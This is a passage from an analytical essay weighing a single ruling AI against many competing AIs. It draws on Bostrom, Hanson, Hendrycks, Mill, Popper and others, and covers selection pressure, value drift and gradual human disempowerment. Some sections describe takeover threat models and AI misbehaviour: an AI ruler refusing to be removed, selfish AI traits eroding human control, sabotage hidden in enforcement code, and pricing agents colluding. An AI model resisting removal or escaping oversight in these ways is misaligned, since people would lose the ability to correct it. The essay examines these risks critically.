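4. Only an outside threat can make such parts keep cooperating, and a singleton faces no outside threat.

The essay concludes that the singleton's parts would compete for control and sometimes go to war. War would destroy any values that didn't help a faction win, so the singleton would lose its unity and original purpose.

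The first premise is stronger than Bostrom's definition requires, since a world republic could change its values and remain a singleton. But it fits the singleton the essay is mainly about, an AI built to enforce one set of values forever.

The essay does argue for the second premise, on the grounds that any value system is a simplified model of the world and can't anticipate everything. Its example is liberty in America, a fairly clear idea in the 18th century that has become ambiguous, and in some ways harmful, through its own success. Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to store a mind that understood the founders' values is a partial reply, since the institution could ask that mind what liberty meant in new circumstances. The founders' values might still be too vague to settle some questions. Even so, the example shows only that values need reinterpreting, not that "value and identity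 stability are just impossible," as the essay claims.

The essay supports only part of its third premise. Intelligence agencies, military branches, industries and cities do develop politics of their own, even when they agree about ultimate values. The essay also points out that some questions can only be settled by building things. A civilization might have to try two incompatible kinds of technology on a large scale, and the two projects would then compete for land and resources. But the essay asserts without argument that these conflicts are irreconcilable and that no possible system could control them.

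Human officials, such as those in a navy, want promotions and money for their own organization, but AIs might not. Copies of an AI that cared only about the common goal could run air defense one week and farms the next, and wouldn't mind if someone closed their project. But such copies might be hard to make. If developers trained one AI for years to win battles and another to increase harvests, each might come to care about its own task more than the common goal. Resetting the AIs often could limit this, except in jobs that require long experience.

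The essay gives little argument for the fourth premise. It says that minds and states are only relatively unified, and only while they work against outside resistance, but it doesn't examine any cases of one breaking up after a threat disappeared. It also says there is no evidence that full unity is possible. This lack of evidence counts only weakly against AI unity, because nobody has yet built a large group of AIs known to share one goal. The essay also appeals to mathematical limits on what a system can prove about itself, but a ruler might manage without such proof.

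*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) offers some support for the idea that powerful rulers are fragile. In its model, factions in a state choose between accepting the status quo and starting a costly rebellion. A little dissatisfaction usually does no harm, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they checked the model by testing how sensitive its results were to its assumptions. The model also gives factions separate interests from the start. If a singleton's parts had no separate interests, no faction would gain by rebelling, so the Palladium argument depends mainly on its third premise.

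If the essay is right, stagnation under a singleton wouldn't last forever, because independent powers would eventually return. But the essay also concludes that AGI, if it works, will cause human extinction, and it recommends slowing AI development to give the world more time to adapt.

### Surviving by suppressing criticism

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch describes static societies, which can remain stable for a long time by preventing improvement. Their ideas change too slowly for anyone to notice, and survive by disabling criticism. Deutsch calls such ideas anti-rational memes. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026) gives "Because I say so" as an everyday example. Dynamic societies, by contrast, keep producing better ideas, and rely on ideas that survive because people criticize them and still find them useful.

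In a static society, customs, laws and taboos forbid people to try variations, as Life Club's *The Beginning of Infinity Summary and Review* explains. The society has to suppress creativity, because people who experimented would soon find alternatives to its traditions. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch contrasts Athens, where criticism flourished, with Sparta, which suppressed change, and counts Easter Island as another closed society. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking people progress by finding and correcting their mistakes. A society that forbids criticism will therefore struggle with any problem its traditions don't cover.

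This is a serious problem for a singleton that wants to keep its values fixed. If it banned every argument that might cause drift, it would be running a static society.

The best reply is that a singleton AI may not need to suppress criticism or free inquiry to keep its goal. Human societies have to teach their values to every generation, and any child might learn something different, but a new copy of the AI would have the goal from the start. It might consider arguments against the goal without giving it up, much as a parent can listen to an argument that all children matter equally and still put their own child first.

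It's unclear whether this would work for an AI capable of original thought. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, wants AGI to be free to form its own conjectures. An AI that could invent new theories of physics could presumably also invent new ideas about what it should want, and its developers might not be able to prevent that without weakening its ability to invent theories.

Deutsch's distinction doesn't depend on the number of rulers. Sparta was static despite having plenty of rivals, and it defeated Athens in 404 BC. A singleton could be dynamic if it let its members criticize its policies and goals, and rival AIs would all run static societies if each of them banned criticism. Rivals would still make such bans harder to maintain, because critics could leave and people could see whether life was better elsewhere.

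## The case that competition among AIs erodes what people value

Rivals can punish a ruler for growing lazy or silencing its critics, but they can also punish anyone who spends time and money on things that don't help them win. Scott Alexander described this danger in "Meditations on Moloch". It doesn't require any AI to be malicious, only that some AIs gain resources faster than others for reasons that have little to do with what people care about.

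### Why selection could apply to AIs

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits make their holders multiply faster. These conditions can be met without genes or bodies.

Software minds could meet these conditions more easily than animals do. Developers train systems with different abilities and habits, which provides the variation. A copy inherits every trait of the original, whereas a child gets only half of each parent's genes. The number of copies could also grow very fast and very unequally, because a program that earned more than its running costs could pay for a second copy the same day.

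*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman, describes how employers could use computer emulations of human workers. An employer could save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when the worker was most productive, and start a copy from that moment for each short task. The copy would begin rested and free of distractions, and the employer could delete it afterwards. Much of the gain depends on the copies not objecting, so employers would have a reason to copy workers who accepted deletion and avoid those who wanted to go on living. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all workers might accept deletion, even if nobody had set out to change what workers wanted.

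### Bostrom's two bad endings

Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" describes two futures in which civilization keeps growing more complex and productive while losing what made it worth having.

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" describes a scenario called "the mindless outsourcers", in which people who have become software hand mental tasks to specialized programs that do them better. They might begin with arithmetic and go on to planning and judgment. Anyone who refuses falls behind. Nobody decides to stop being conscious, but if the efficient programs aren't conscious, a civilization could produce technological wonders with nobody there to experience them. This depends on whether a conscious mind is less efficient than the alternatives, which nobody knows.

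In the other future, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what they enjoy. Humans probably like music, jokes and play partly because these things helped their ancestors, for instance by letting them show off their abilities to mates and allies. A digital mind could show its abilities more easily by letting an employer test it. The most successful minds might then do nothing but repetitive work.

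Bostrom distinguishes agents that spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake from agents that put everything into expanding. He says the expanders could outcompete the others in two senses. The expanders might take a growing share of the world's resources while the others also got richer, or the others might have less and less until they died out.

### What a small difference in growth does

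Suppose that agents who spend on what they value grow by 4% a year, and pure expanders grow by 5%, both compounded continuously. The first group starts with 99% of all resources. For every unit the expanders own after *t* years, the first group owns

99 × e^(−0.01*t*) units.

This reaches 1 when *t* is 100 × ln 99, or about 460 years, and each group then owns half. After another 460 years the positions have reversed, and the first group owns about 1%.

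But the first group's resources have grown by a factor of about 10 quadrillion over the 920 years, so the expanders have outcompeted that group only in Bostrom's milder sense.

Growth like that can't continue, because the matter and energy within reach are limited. Once the total stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. The first group could keep its 1% and live well on it if property were secure. Otherwise, the expanders could spend 99 times as much on weapons, and the milder kind of defeat could turn into the worse kind.

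The result also depends on the size of the gap. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the first group would take about 4,600 years to fall to half. That is still a short time for the civilizations Finnveden and colleagues are considering, which might last for millions of years.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could change what the world selects for. Suppose one group owns 99% of everything and grows at 4%, while expanders own the rest and grow at 5%. A tax that took a fifth of the expanders' growth would bring them down to 4%, and the first group would keep its 99% indefinitely. If only one country imposed this tax, expanders elsewhere would keep growing at 5% and would eventually own almost everything. The tax therefore has to apply everywhere, and somebody has to introduce it while the expanders are still too weak to refuse.

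### A race between the stars

Hanson applied similar reasoning to space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he models colonists who send out "seeds", spacecraft that land at a star, grow a colony and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists have varied values and are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. If this continues long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the original settlers wanted.

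Suppose each colony on the frontier launches a million seeds and two survive to found new colonies, one more than is needed to replace it. Some colonists could give up this surplus for speed, perhaps by launching sooner with fewer seeds. They would reach the next stars first, and their descendants would make the same choice. The frontier stops changing only when no surplus is left, at which point each colony grows enormously but only one of its seeds survives on average.

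A police force could hardly prevent this, because it couldn't catch a seed that was already traveling at close to the speed of light.

In Hanson's model, colonists may leave large amounts of resources untouched behind the frontier, although the paper's title suggests they would use up everything. Few colonists stay behind the frontier, and those who do are hurrying to catch up. Hanson uses this to explain how a lone inhabited star like the sun could exist in a region that others had already passed through.

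Selection also needs many generations to produce such extreme behavior. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilization could settle the universe, points out that the colonists in Hanson's model travel short distances and so go through many generations. A civilization that sent probes directly to distant galaxies would go through few. But the paper's long-range plan isn't designed for speed, and competition within the civilization might push it toward a different plan. In Hanson's later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), competition determines the outcome only if humanity's descendants don't coordinate strongly enough during a crucial era.

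### Would the successful AIs be selfish?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and militaries are now creating the environment in which AIs will evolve, and that the most successful AIs will probably have undesirable traits. Species that look after themselves usually do better than species that make sacrifices for others, and he expects AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans to have the same advantage.

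"Selfish" here describes a trait's effects, not an AI's intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts any trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. For instance, an AI might help engineers build a more intelligent AI whose workings were harder to understand. The engineers would be pleased, and the first AI might have no aim except to help them, but people would have less control over the new system than over the old one.

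One objection is that humans do most of the selecting. Dog breeders produced animals that are friendlier than wolves, and customers presumably want AIs that do as they're told. This could strongly favor good behavior as long as buyers can see what they are getting and suffer the consequences of choosing badly. In the example of the AI that is harder to understand, neither condition quite holds. Buyers see the improvement immediately, while the loss of control may not matter for years and then affects everyone. Human selection is therefore better protection against crude selfishness, such as an AI that steals from its owner, than against harmful traits that buyers like.

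Species that aren't altruistic can still help one another when both gain, as bees and flowers have done for a very long time. AIs and humans could have a similar relationship, but only as long as humans had something to offer.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is about what happens when humans no longer have much to offer. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI seizes power and there is no sudden jump in what AIs can do.

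Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike, and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these systems can't run without people. Employers have to pay workers, who spend the money on things they want. About 60% of US economic output has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a cruel government has some interest in keeping its people alive and productive.

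Competition could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A company that insisted on human approval for each decision would lose business to one that let AIs decide. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that an AI might soon have, which would make them even easier to replace. A government that raised its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that had grown rich through AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so losses in one area would make it harder for people to resist losses in the others.

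In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people have plenty of money but a shrinking share of the total, and most of the economy eventually serves purposes unrelated to them. This resembles what happens to the 4% group. In the worse outcome, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford food even though the economy is richer than ever.

The path to the worse outcome is less certain. Workers who lose their wages might still own shares, and governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possibilities, but both would depend on laws that people had less and less power to defend. AIs might also remain obedient while a few human owners end up with the power. Many people would find that just as bad, but competition would then have taken power from most humans rather than all of them.

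A singleton wouldn't automatically solve this problem either. A world government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have as little reason to serve them as competing states would. It could protect them, since no rival would punish it for doing so, but whether it did would depend on its goals.

### When competition doesn't decide

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He asks what would have to be true to avoid such a future.

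His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and nobody could have organized humanity to choose anything else.

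Much of modern life doesn't seem to fit this pattern. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although relaxing the restrictions would probably make them more competitive. He suggests two reasons competition might be unusually weak today. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes so quickly that one way of life has little time to drive out the others before conditions change. Both protections could disappear if growth and invention eventually ended.

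Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Independent powers could agree not to use them. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors, as the people of the Andaman Islands could ignore farmers until ships were good enough to reach them. If none of these conditions holds, he finds it hard to see what would stop competition from determining the future.

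He turns this into a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each condition fails. He doesn't defend any particular numbers, but suppose someone gives world government a 60% chance, strong coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and strong defense a 30% chance if there is neither. The limit is then

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14%.

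Somebody who gave each condition an 80% chance would get a lower limit of only 0.8%. The method is therefore better at showing that the possibility is hard to rule out than at showing that it's likely. The true figure could be much higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the outcome. But the calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, and including it would lower the figure.

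Assadi defines an evolutionary future by its lack of choice, so it need not be a bad one. He points out that the present world contains many good things even though evolution produced much of it. But there's no reason to expect what wins to match what is good perfectly. If the best futures are many times better than decent ones, even a moderate mismatch could lose a great deal of value.

### Would exact copying stop selection?

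Animals evolve partly because their genes mutate randomly, but error correction might keep an AI's goals the same for a very long time. If so, an AI that cared about human happiness would have descendants that cared about it too, and no amount of competition would turn them into AIs that cared only about expanding.

Exact copying protects each AI's goals, but not those goals' share of the world. In the example of the 4% and 5% groups, every agent keeps its original goals for 920 years, and the expanders still end up with 99%. Exact copying even strengthens one of the conditions for selection, which is reliable inheritance. It would prevent selection among values only if all the AIs started with the same values, or if those with different values could all grow equally fast.

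### Compete first and spend later

An agent that cares about happiness could perhaps behave exactly like a pure expander while the competition lasted, then spend what it had gained on happy lives. If the 4% group had saved as much as its rivals and grown at 5%, it would still have had its 99% after 920 years. Assadi credits Shulman with first making this argument, and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, with developing it.

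The argument works best for the race to settle space. A probe that can navigate between galaxies and build factories already has to carry a huge amount of information. Adding an instruction to create good lives after the race might slow it by one part in a trillion. At close to the speed of light, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of 10 billion light-years. Chance collisions with dust would matter far more. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies are within reach. If there were always more stars to claim, even a tiny disadvantage would eventually add up, and the right time to stop competing might never come.

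Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends the idea to competition on Earth. It holds that a group of people with trustworthy AIs can do whatever an AI with bad goals and similar resources can do to gain long-run influence. If people control 99% of resources, they could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the hostile AI, and have every group copy the AI's strategy. They should then end up with about 99% of the influence, and they could decide later what to do with it.

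If this is right, values and competition will "decouple", meaning that how well an agent competes will no longer depend on what it wants. There are several reasons why they might not:

- Some strategies help only one side. An AI that doesn't need food or clean air could start a war or release a disease that harmed people much more than it harmed the AI.
- Many people won't want to save everything for the distant future. Someone who wants a good life now can't postpone it for 10 billion years, so even if patience rescues some values, competition will still select against impatient ones.
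- Winning a star doesn't guarantee keeping it. If those who stop to enjoy their resources are easy to attack, they'll have to keep spending on defense.
- An agent that insists on descendants with the same values has to check them. A rival that is content with any powerful descendant can copy itself more freely and try riskier designs.

Supporters of decoupling reply to the last point that an AI with the energy of a whole star could easily spare what checking requires, and that creating a hostile descendant would do it far more harm. But checking may become harder as minds become more capable. It might also be hardest early on, when competition is intense and nobody has worked out a reliable method. In the growth example, if checking slowed growth by a thousandth of a percentage point, the careful group would take about 460,000 years to fall from 99% to half, which might be slow enough for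 the race to end first. If checking slowed growth by a full percentage point, the same fall would take only 460 years.

The argument for patience is strong for a civilization with secure borders, reliable copies and a race that will end. Ordinary people may have none of these during the first decades of competition among advanced AIs, so the argument is much weaker for them.

### Agreements without a ruler

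Competitors could agree to stop competing in the ways they all dislike. Bostrom thinks this requires a singleton, but Assadi gives examples of people doing it without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licenses and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers themselves caught anyone who cheated. Countries have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

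AIs might be able to make stronger promises than people can. They could put large sums under the control of a program that paid out only if everyone complied. Rivals could also jointly build enforcers like those Finnveden and colleagues consider, which Assadi calls "treaty bots". Some writers expect AIs to show one another their code, so that each could see whether the others meant to keep their word.

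Assadi doubts that this would work as well as its supporters hope. The code of an AI built like today's systems might be no easier to read than a human brain. Jointly built machines could contain sabotage, and he cites a 2015 programming contest to show how hard sabotage is to spot. Contestants wrote software that was supposed to confirm whether an object was a real warhead, as part of an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program appeared to work properly, but it could approve an object containing very little nuclear material, which would have let a country pretend to dismantle weapons it was secretly keeping. A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, though the two sides could still have misunderstood what the program was meant to do.

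An agreement must also cover almost everyone. The expanders in the growth example began with 1% of resources. If they had begun with 0.01%, they would have reached half only about 460 years later. Members would therefore have to stop even very small outsiders from growing, by force if necessary. They would have plenty of time to notice an outsider growing on Earth, but would be much less likely to catch one that had already left for another star.

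Assadi still suspects that agreements are a more promising goal than a world government, because a world government could become a global tyranny.

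## The case for keeping many AIs and many ideas

The risk of tyranny is one reason not to put a single power in charge. Pluralists also want many AIs and many ideas because even a well-meaning ruler might be wrong, and somebody has to be able to discover the mistake.

### Mill and Popper on being wrong

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). Anyone who silences an opinion, he argued, assumes they can't be mistaken about it. The silenced opinion may be true, and then everyone loses the chance to correct an error. More often it is partly true and contains some of the truth missing from the prevailing view. Even if it is false, people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them and repeat them as empty formulas.

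Mill anticipated the objection that governments have to act on their best judgment, and so may suppress opinions they are confident are harmful. He answered that people are entitled to such confidence only if everyone has been free to refute them and nobody has succeeded. He meant this to cover morals as well as facts. One of his examples was Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the wisest and best rulers. Marcus persecuted Christians because he sincerely thought they would destroy society.

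Popper applied a similar argument to rulers. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he objected to the old question of who should rule, because answers such as "the wise" encourage people to hand over power without keeping a way to take it back. He preferred to ask how institutions could stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. His test of a democracy was whether people could remove their government without bloodshed.

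Neither argument strictly requires several AIs, since a single AI that welcomed criticism and let people replace it would satisfy both. But if one AI held all the real power, its critics could remove it only with its consent, and an AI that was wrong about its own merits might refuse.

### Critics less wise than the ruler

Mill thought liberty was for people who could improve through discussion. He accepted despotism over societies he considered incapable of this, provided it aimed at their improvement. An AI far wiser than humans might put all of humanity in that group and use Mill's exception to justify its rule.

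Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, concede part of the point. One traditional argument for democracy is that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, a large majority is almost always right. They expect this argument to weaken as technology makes individual predictions very accurate, since adding more votes will then improve little. (Whether a varied group would still find things that one strong AI missed is a separate question.)

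Popper's argument requires much less of the critics. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know the best policy. Similarly, a patient can tell a doctor that the pain has got worse without knowing any medicine.

People also know things they can't put into words, such as what they would give up for a shorter commute. An AI could analyze reported information better than any market, but it would still have to offer people choices to learn what they want. This gives a wise AI a good reason to consult people, but not to let them overrule it.

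The reason to let people overrule an AI ruler is that they can't check whether it is wise. To people who understand far less than it does, a wise AI and a merely persuasive one would look much the same. Removing a wise ruler by mistake would do harm, but that harm might be temporary, whereas the harm from a foolish ruler they couldn't remove could be permanent.

This reasoning works only if failures become visible. A ruler that shaped what people wanted could fail them badly without anyone complaining, and some mistakes might take centuries to become apparent.

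Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of moral reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions most people reject. They would let it defend its conclusions in public but give it no special power to impose them. They admit it might persuade hardly anyone. If the AI were right, people could go on doing something terrible for a long time, and pluralists have to accept that risk.

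### Learning from early failures

Millidge's case for many AIs is more practical. The developers of an AI that will rule forever have to get its values right on the first attempt. With many AIs, a flawed first system needn't matter much, because better ones will soon outgrow it and their developers will have learned from its faults. He thinks people almost never solve difficult problems without feedback. He says alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to write a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing any such model. A few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that work reasonably well.

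This argument depends on how often people can recover from a failure and how many AIs they build. Suppose, for illustration, that each new AI has a 30% chance of having seriously wrong values. For a singleton, that is also the chance of a permanent disaster. With many AIs, suppose people can recover from 19 failures in 20, so that each new system brings a 1.5% chance of permanent disaster. The total risk is then about 14% after ten systems and just over 30% after 24, which is no better than with a singleton.

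More attempts therefore help in the long run only if people get better at making them. If the risk halved with each new system, the total risk would never exceed 3%. But lessons from one system may not carry over to the next. Methods that work on models whose mistakes people can see might fail on models that can hide them, and a successor won't correct a fault it inherited.

### Choosing institutions instead of a destination

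Goldstein and Salib think that writers on the long-run future spend too much effort describing good outcomes and too little on the institutions that might find them. They compare these writers with Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis. He didn't foresee how liberal countries would respond, and no one could have predicted the details. Goldstein and Salib expect markets under democratic government to adapt to AI in similarly unpredictable ways.

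Goldstein and Salib illustrate the difference with a choice between two strategies. A small group with good values could seize power and aim for a future worth 50% of the best possible one, with a 20% chance of success. Or society could keep its markets and elections and reach 45% for certain. Seizing power is worth only 10% on average, but it is the only way to reach 50%, so somebody who insisted on that target might prefer it. Goldstein and Salib would keep markets and elections, and by their reasoning this would still be the better choice if it reached only 15%. The example assumes that liberal institutions survive, which many of their opponents doubt.

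Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence even without a coup. Goldstein and Salib reply that voters who lose their wages will demand redistribution, and that the people who receive the money will remain the economy's main customers. They also dispute the claim that a government funded by taxes on AI would stop listening to its citizens. That claim draws on research into oil states, where the government owns the oil and needs few people to extract it. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would still depend on their taxes. If one company owned all the AIs, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or seize its wealth.

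The reply is strong as long as elections decide who controls the police and army. A company whose AIs served as the police and army might ignore the vote. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy might work very differently if the government owned one dominant AI than if many people owned good ones.

Having many AIs could also break democracy. If every AI had a vote, anyone with enough money could buy computing power and use it to run copies that shared their politics. Goldstein and Salib suggest remedies such as denying the vote to AIs that merely serve an owner, capping AIs' total share of the vote, and limiting how fast they reproduce. To keep most other decisions open to revision, many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

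### The limits of acting alone

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, criticize developers for training and testing AIs mostly against a fixed world, then releasing them into one where people, companies and other AIs react to them. In one imagined example, competing reservation AIs learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Every AI has done its job, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty.

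The usual model of a lone agent is a Markov decision process, which includes the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the world moves from state *s* to *s*′ if the agent takes action *a*. This probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Once other agents notice the policy and adapt to it, the probability does depend on the policy, and good results in testing no longer guarantee good results after release. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in others' behavior, the more reason they have to change that behavior. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining.

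Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable AI could predict people's reactions, because people react to predictions too. For example, traders who find a pattern in share prices tend to destroy it by trading on it. Even if an AI predicted everything correctly, people who had no say in its decisions might consider them illegitimate and refuse to cooperate.

This is a good argument against designing an AI as if nobody else existed, but a weaker one against a singleton. If a ruler's plans kept failing because people adapted to them, the ruler could restrict what people were allowed to do, and their refusal to cooperate would matter only while the ruler needed them.

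Trivedi and colleagues don't expect many AIs to cooperate automatically either. Competition favors cooperation when the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognize one another and can punish cheats, but AIs often deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries. In experiments the paper cites, pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. So customers could pay monopoly prices even with many AIs in the market, unless somebody designed rules to prevent it.

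Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that plurality has benefits within a single mind. Evolution gave animals many partly independent drives that restrain one another. For example, if an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, its fear overrides its hunger. Heylighen thinks such conflicts make animals adaptable, because no single drive can push behavior to an extreme.

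Heylighen also argues that a mind with one overriding goal would have far too many possibilities to consider. In chess, 30 options at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10^88 sequences, and real life offers many more. He thinks having many values helps a mind pick out what is relevant. But chess programs, whose only goal is to win, beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. Heylighen would answer that their shortcuts depend on the particular problem. Even if he is right about minds, a single ruling AI could have many values, so his argument doesn't show that power should be divided among several AIs.

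### If people never agree

Mill thought that the number of settled questions would grow as people improved. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject that hope as a basis for AI policy. They describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree, even about ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without making their geometry inconsistent.

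Leibo and colleagues drop the axiom and treat disagreement as permanent. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people have incompatible values. The quilt image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together many different pieces.

In practice, communities would shape the AIs they used, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some authority over AI. An AI that helps comedians could take risks that would be unacceptable in one giving technical support. A system that had to suit every setting would be bland in all of them. Leibo and colleagues also care less about removing every AI's desire for power than about preventing any AI or group from gaining enough power to dominate the rest.

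The paper's evidence for lasting disagreement is that education, information and time to think haven't ended deep disagreements. This evidence covers only human debate so far, so it can't show what much wiser minds would conclude. But the practical advice doesn't depend on disagreement lasting forever, since people have to live together in the meantime. It also doesn't depend on the paper's more radical claim that standards for facts are as culturally contingent as other norms. Someone can doubt that everyone will agree about ethics and still expect engineers everywhere to agree about whether a bridge will stand.

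### A framework for many utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. He therefore proposed a political framework in which people could found, join and leave communities with very different ways of life.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revises this idea for a world with advanced AI. It sorts possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas can move between them.

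| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Each community fixes its own values and traps its members | Nozick's framework: communities stay distinct, but people can move and learn from one another |
| **Weak cultures** | Cultures decay, and no outside influence arrives to revive them | One culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

Nozick's vision of many coexisting communities is difficult to sustain. Closing a culture's borders and filtering what its members hear can protect it from a takeover, but it also traps dissenters and keeps out ideas the community could learn from. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the "Symmetry Problem". Solving it would require defenses that stop hostile influence without stopping honest argument, and it's unclear whether AI will make such defenses possible.

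Ramsahoye doesn't value variety for its own sake. He would consider it a moral catastrophe, though a lesser one, if communities stayed different forever without learning which ways of life were better. Here he is closer to Mill than to Leibo and colleagues, who expect no final agreement.

### Who keeps the peace?

Ramsahoye thinks the framework needs a democratic world federation, which would protect the right to leave a community and contain cultures that tried to take over others. If the federation were strong enough, it would itself be a singleton, which is what the pluralists were trying to avoid.

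Some pluralists could accept a singleton that did very little. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilization of many planets with several levels of federation, where the rules become weaker as they cover more territory. The widest level might do little more than keep the peace. But an authority strong enough to keep the peace might also be strong enough to expand its powers. Leibo and colleagues would divide authority among many overlapping bodies, which lowers that risk but makes it harder to act quickly against an aggressor.

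A referee could also be stronger than any one community but weaker than all of them together. Suppose ten communities are equally strong, and the referee is as strong as two and a half of them. It can defeat any one or two aggressors, but any three communities can defeat it. The communities could then remove a tyrannical referee, as Popper would want, but three aggressors could also remove a good one unless the other seven defended it.

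This balance would last only while the communities remained roughly equal. If one grew to ten times its original strength, neither the referee nor the other nine together could stop it. The referee would therefore have to limit growth as well as aggression, which would give it much more control over how communities lived.

### When attack is easier than defense

Plurality could be disastrous if one hostile AI were enough to destroy everyone else. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is hostile is

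1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 65%.

If each AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, independent of the others, then whether ten AIs are safer than a single ruling AI depends on how many it takes to ruin the world. If one attacker is enough, ten are much more dangerous. If it takes a majority, ten are much safer, because the chance that six or more are hostile is only about 1 in 7,000. But if the ten are so alike that they all turn out hostile or none do, the risk is 10% whether it takes one attacker or a majority.

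Millidge expects that well-behaved AIs could contain a hostile one, much as societies contain criminals, if defense were at least about as easy as attack. Trivedi and colleagues add that a lone AI has no backup if its values are subtly wrong. Both are good arguments only if defense is strong.

Goldstein and Salib discuss Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that new technology might put enormously destructive weapons within ordinary people's reach. They suggest leaders would then have more reason to share wealth, because they would have more to fear from their citizens. But the same weapons would let one reckless person or AI kill everyone else, so the hypothesis is at least as good a reason for central control.

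The balance between attackers and defenders may also differ by type of attack. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, though he suspects a superintelligent attacker would be very powerful. He finds biological weapons hard to judge, and thinks an established colony in distant space would be difficult to conquer. A plural world would need good enough defenses against every kind of attack, since a single weakness would be enough for an attacker.

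Persuasion could also be a weapon. If AI made propaganda almost irresistible, Ramsahoye says, the framework would have to exclude or even eliminate expansionist cultures. That might save the other communities, but it would give someone the power to decide which cultures could exist.

### What to do about cruel communities

If communities can live by their own rules, some will mistreat their members. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view permits everything. They would defend rules against extreme acts, such as war crimes, as practical conditions for living together, not as timeless truths. They also accept that force sometimes holds a society together, as when the US government enforced school desegregation. Their view gives a clear reason to stop cruelty that threatens the peace, but less reason to stop cruelty that is stable and doesn't disturb neighboring communities.

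Ramsahoye's minimum requirement is instead that people be free to enter and leave. If a regime trapped its members, he might allow targeted, nonviolent intervention to free them. The freedom to leave protects adults who know about life elsewhere and have somewhere to go, but it does much less for small children. It might do nothing for digital minds, since, as Ramsahoye notes, a state could use AI to create members who shared its values and never wanted to leave. A community could meet the requirement even if it created a billion minds that suffered but never asked to leave.

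A stricter rule could protect those minds, but a referee would have to inspect every community and decide which minds mattered and what counted as harming them. Each added protection would give the referee more power.
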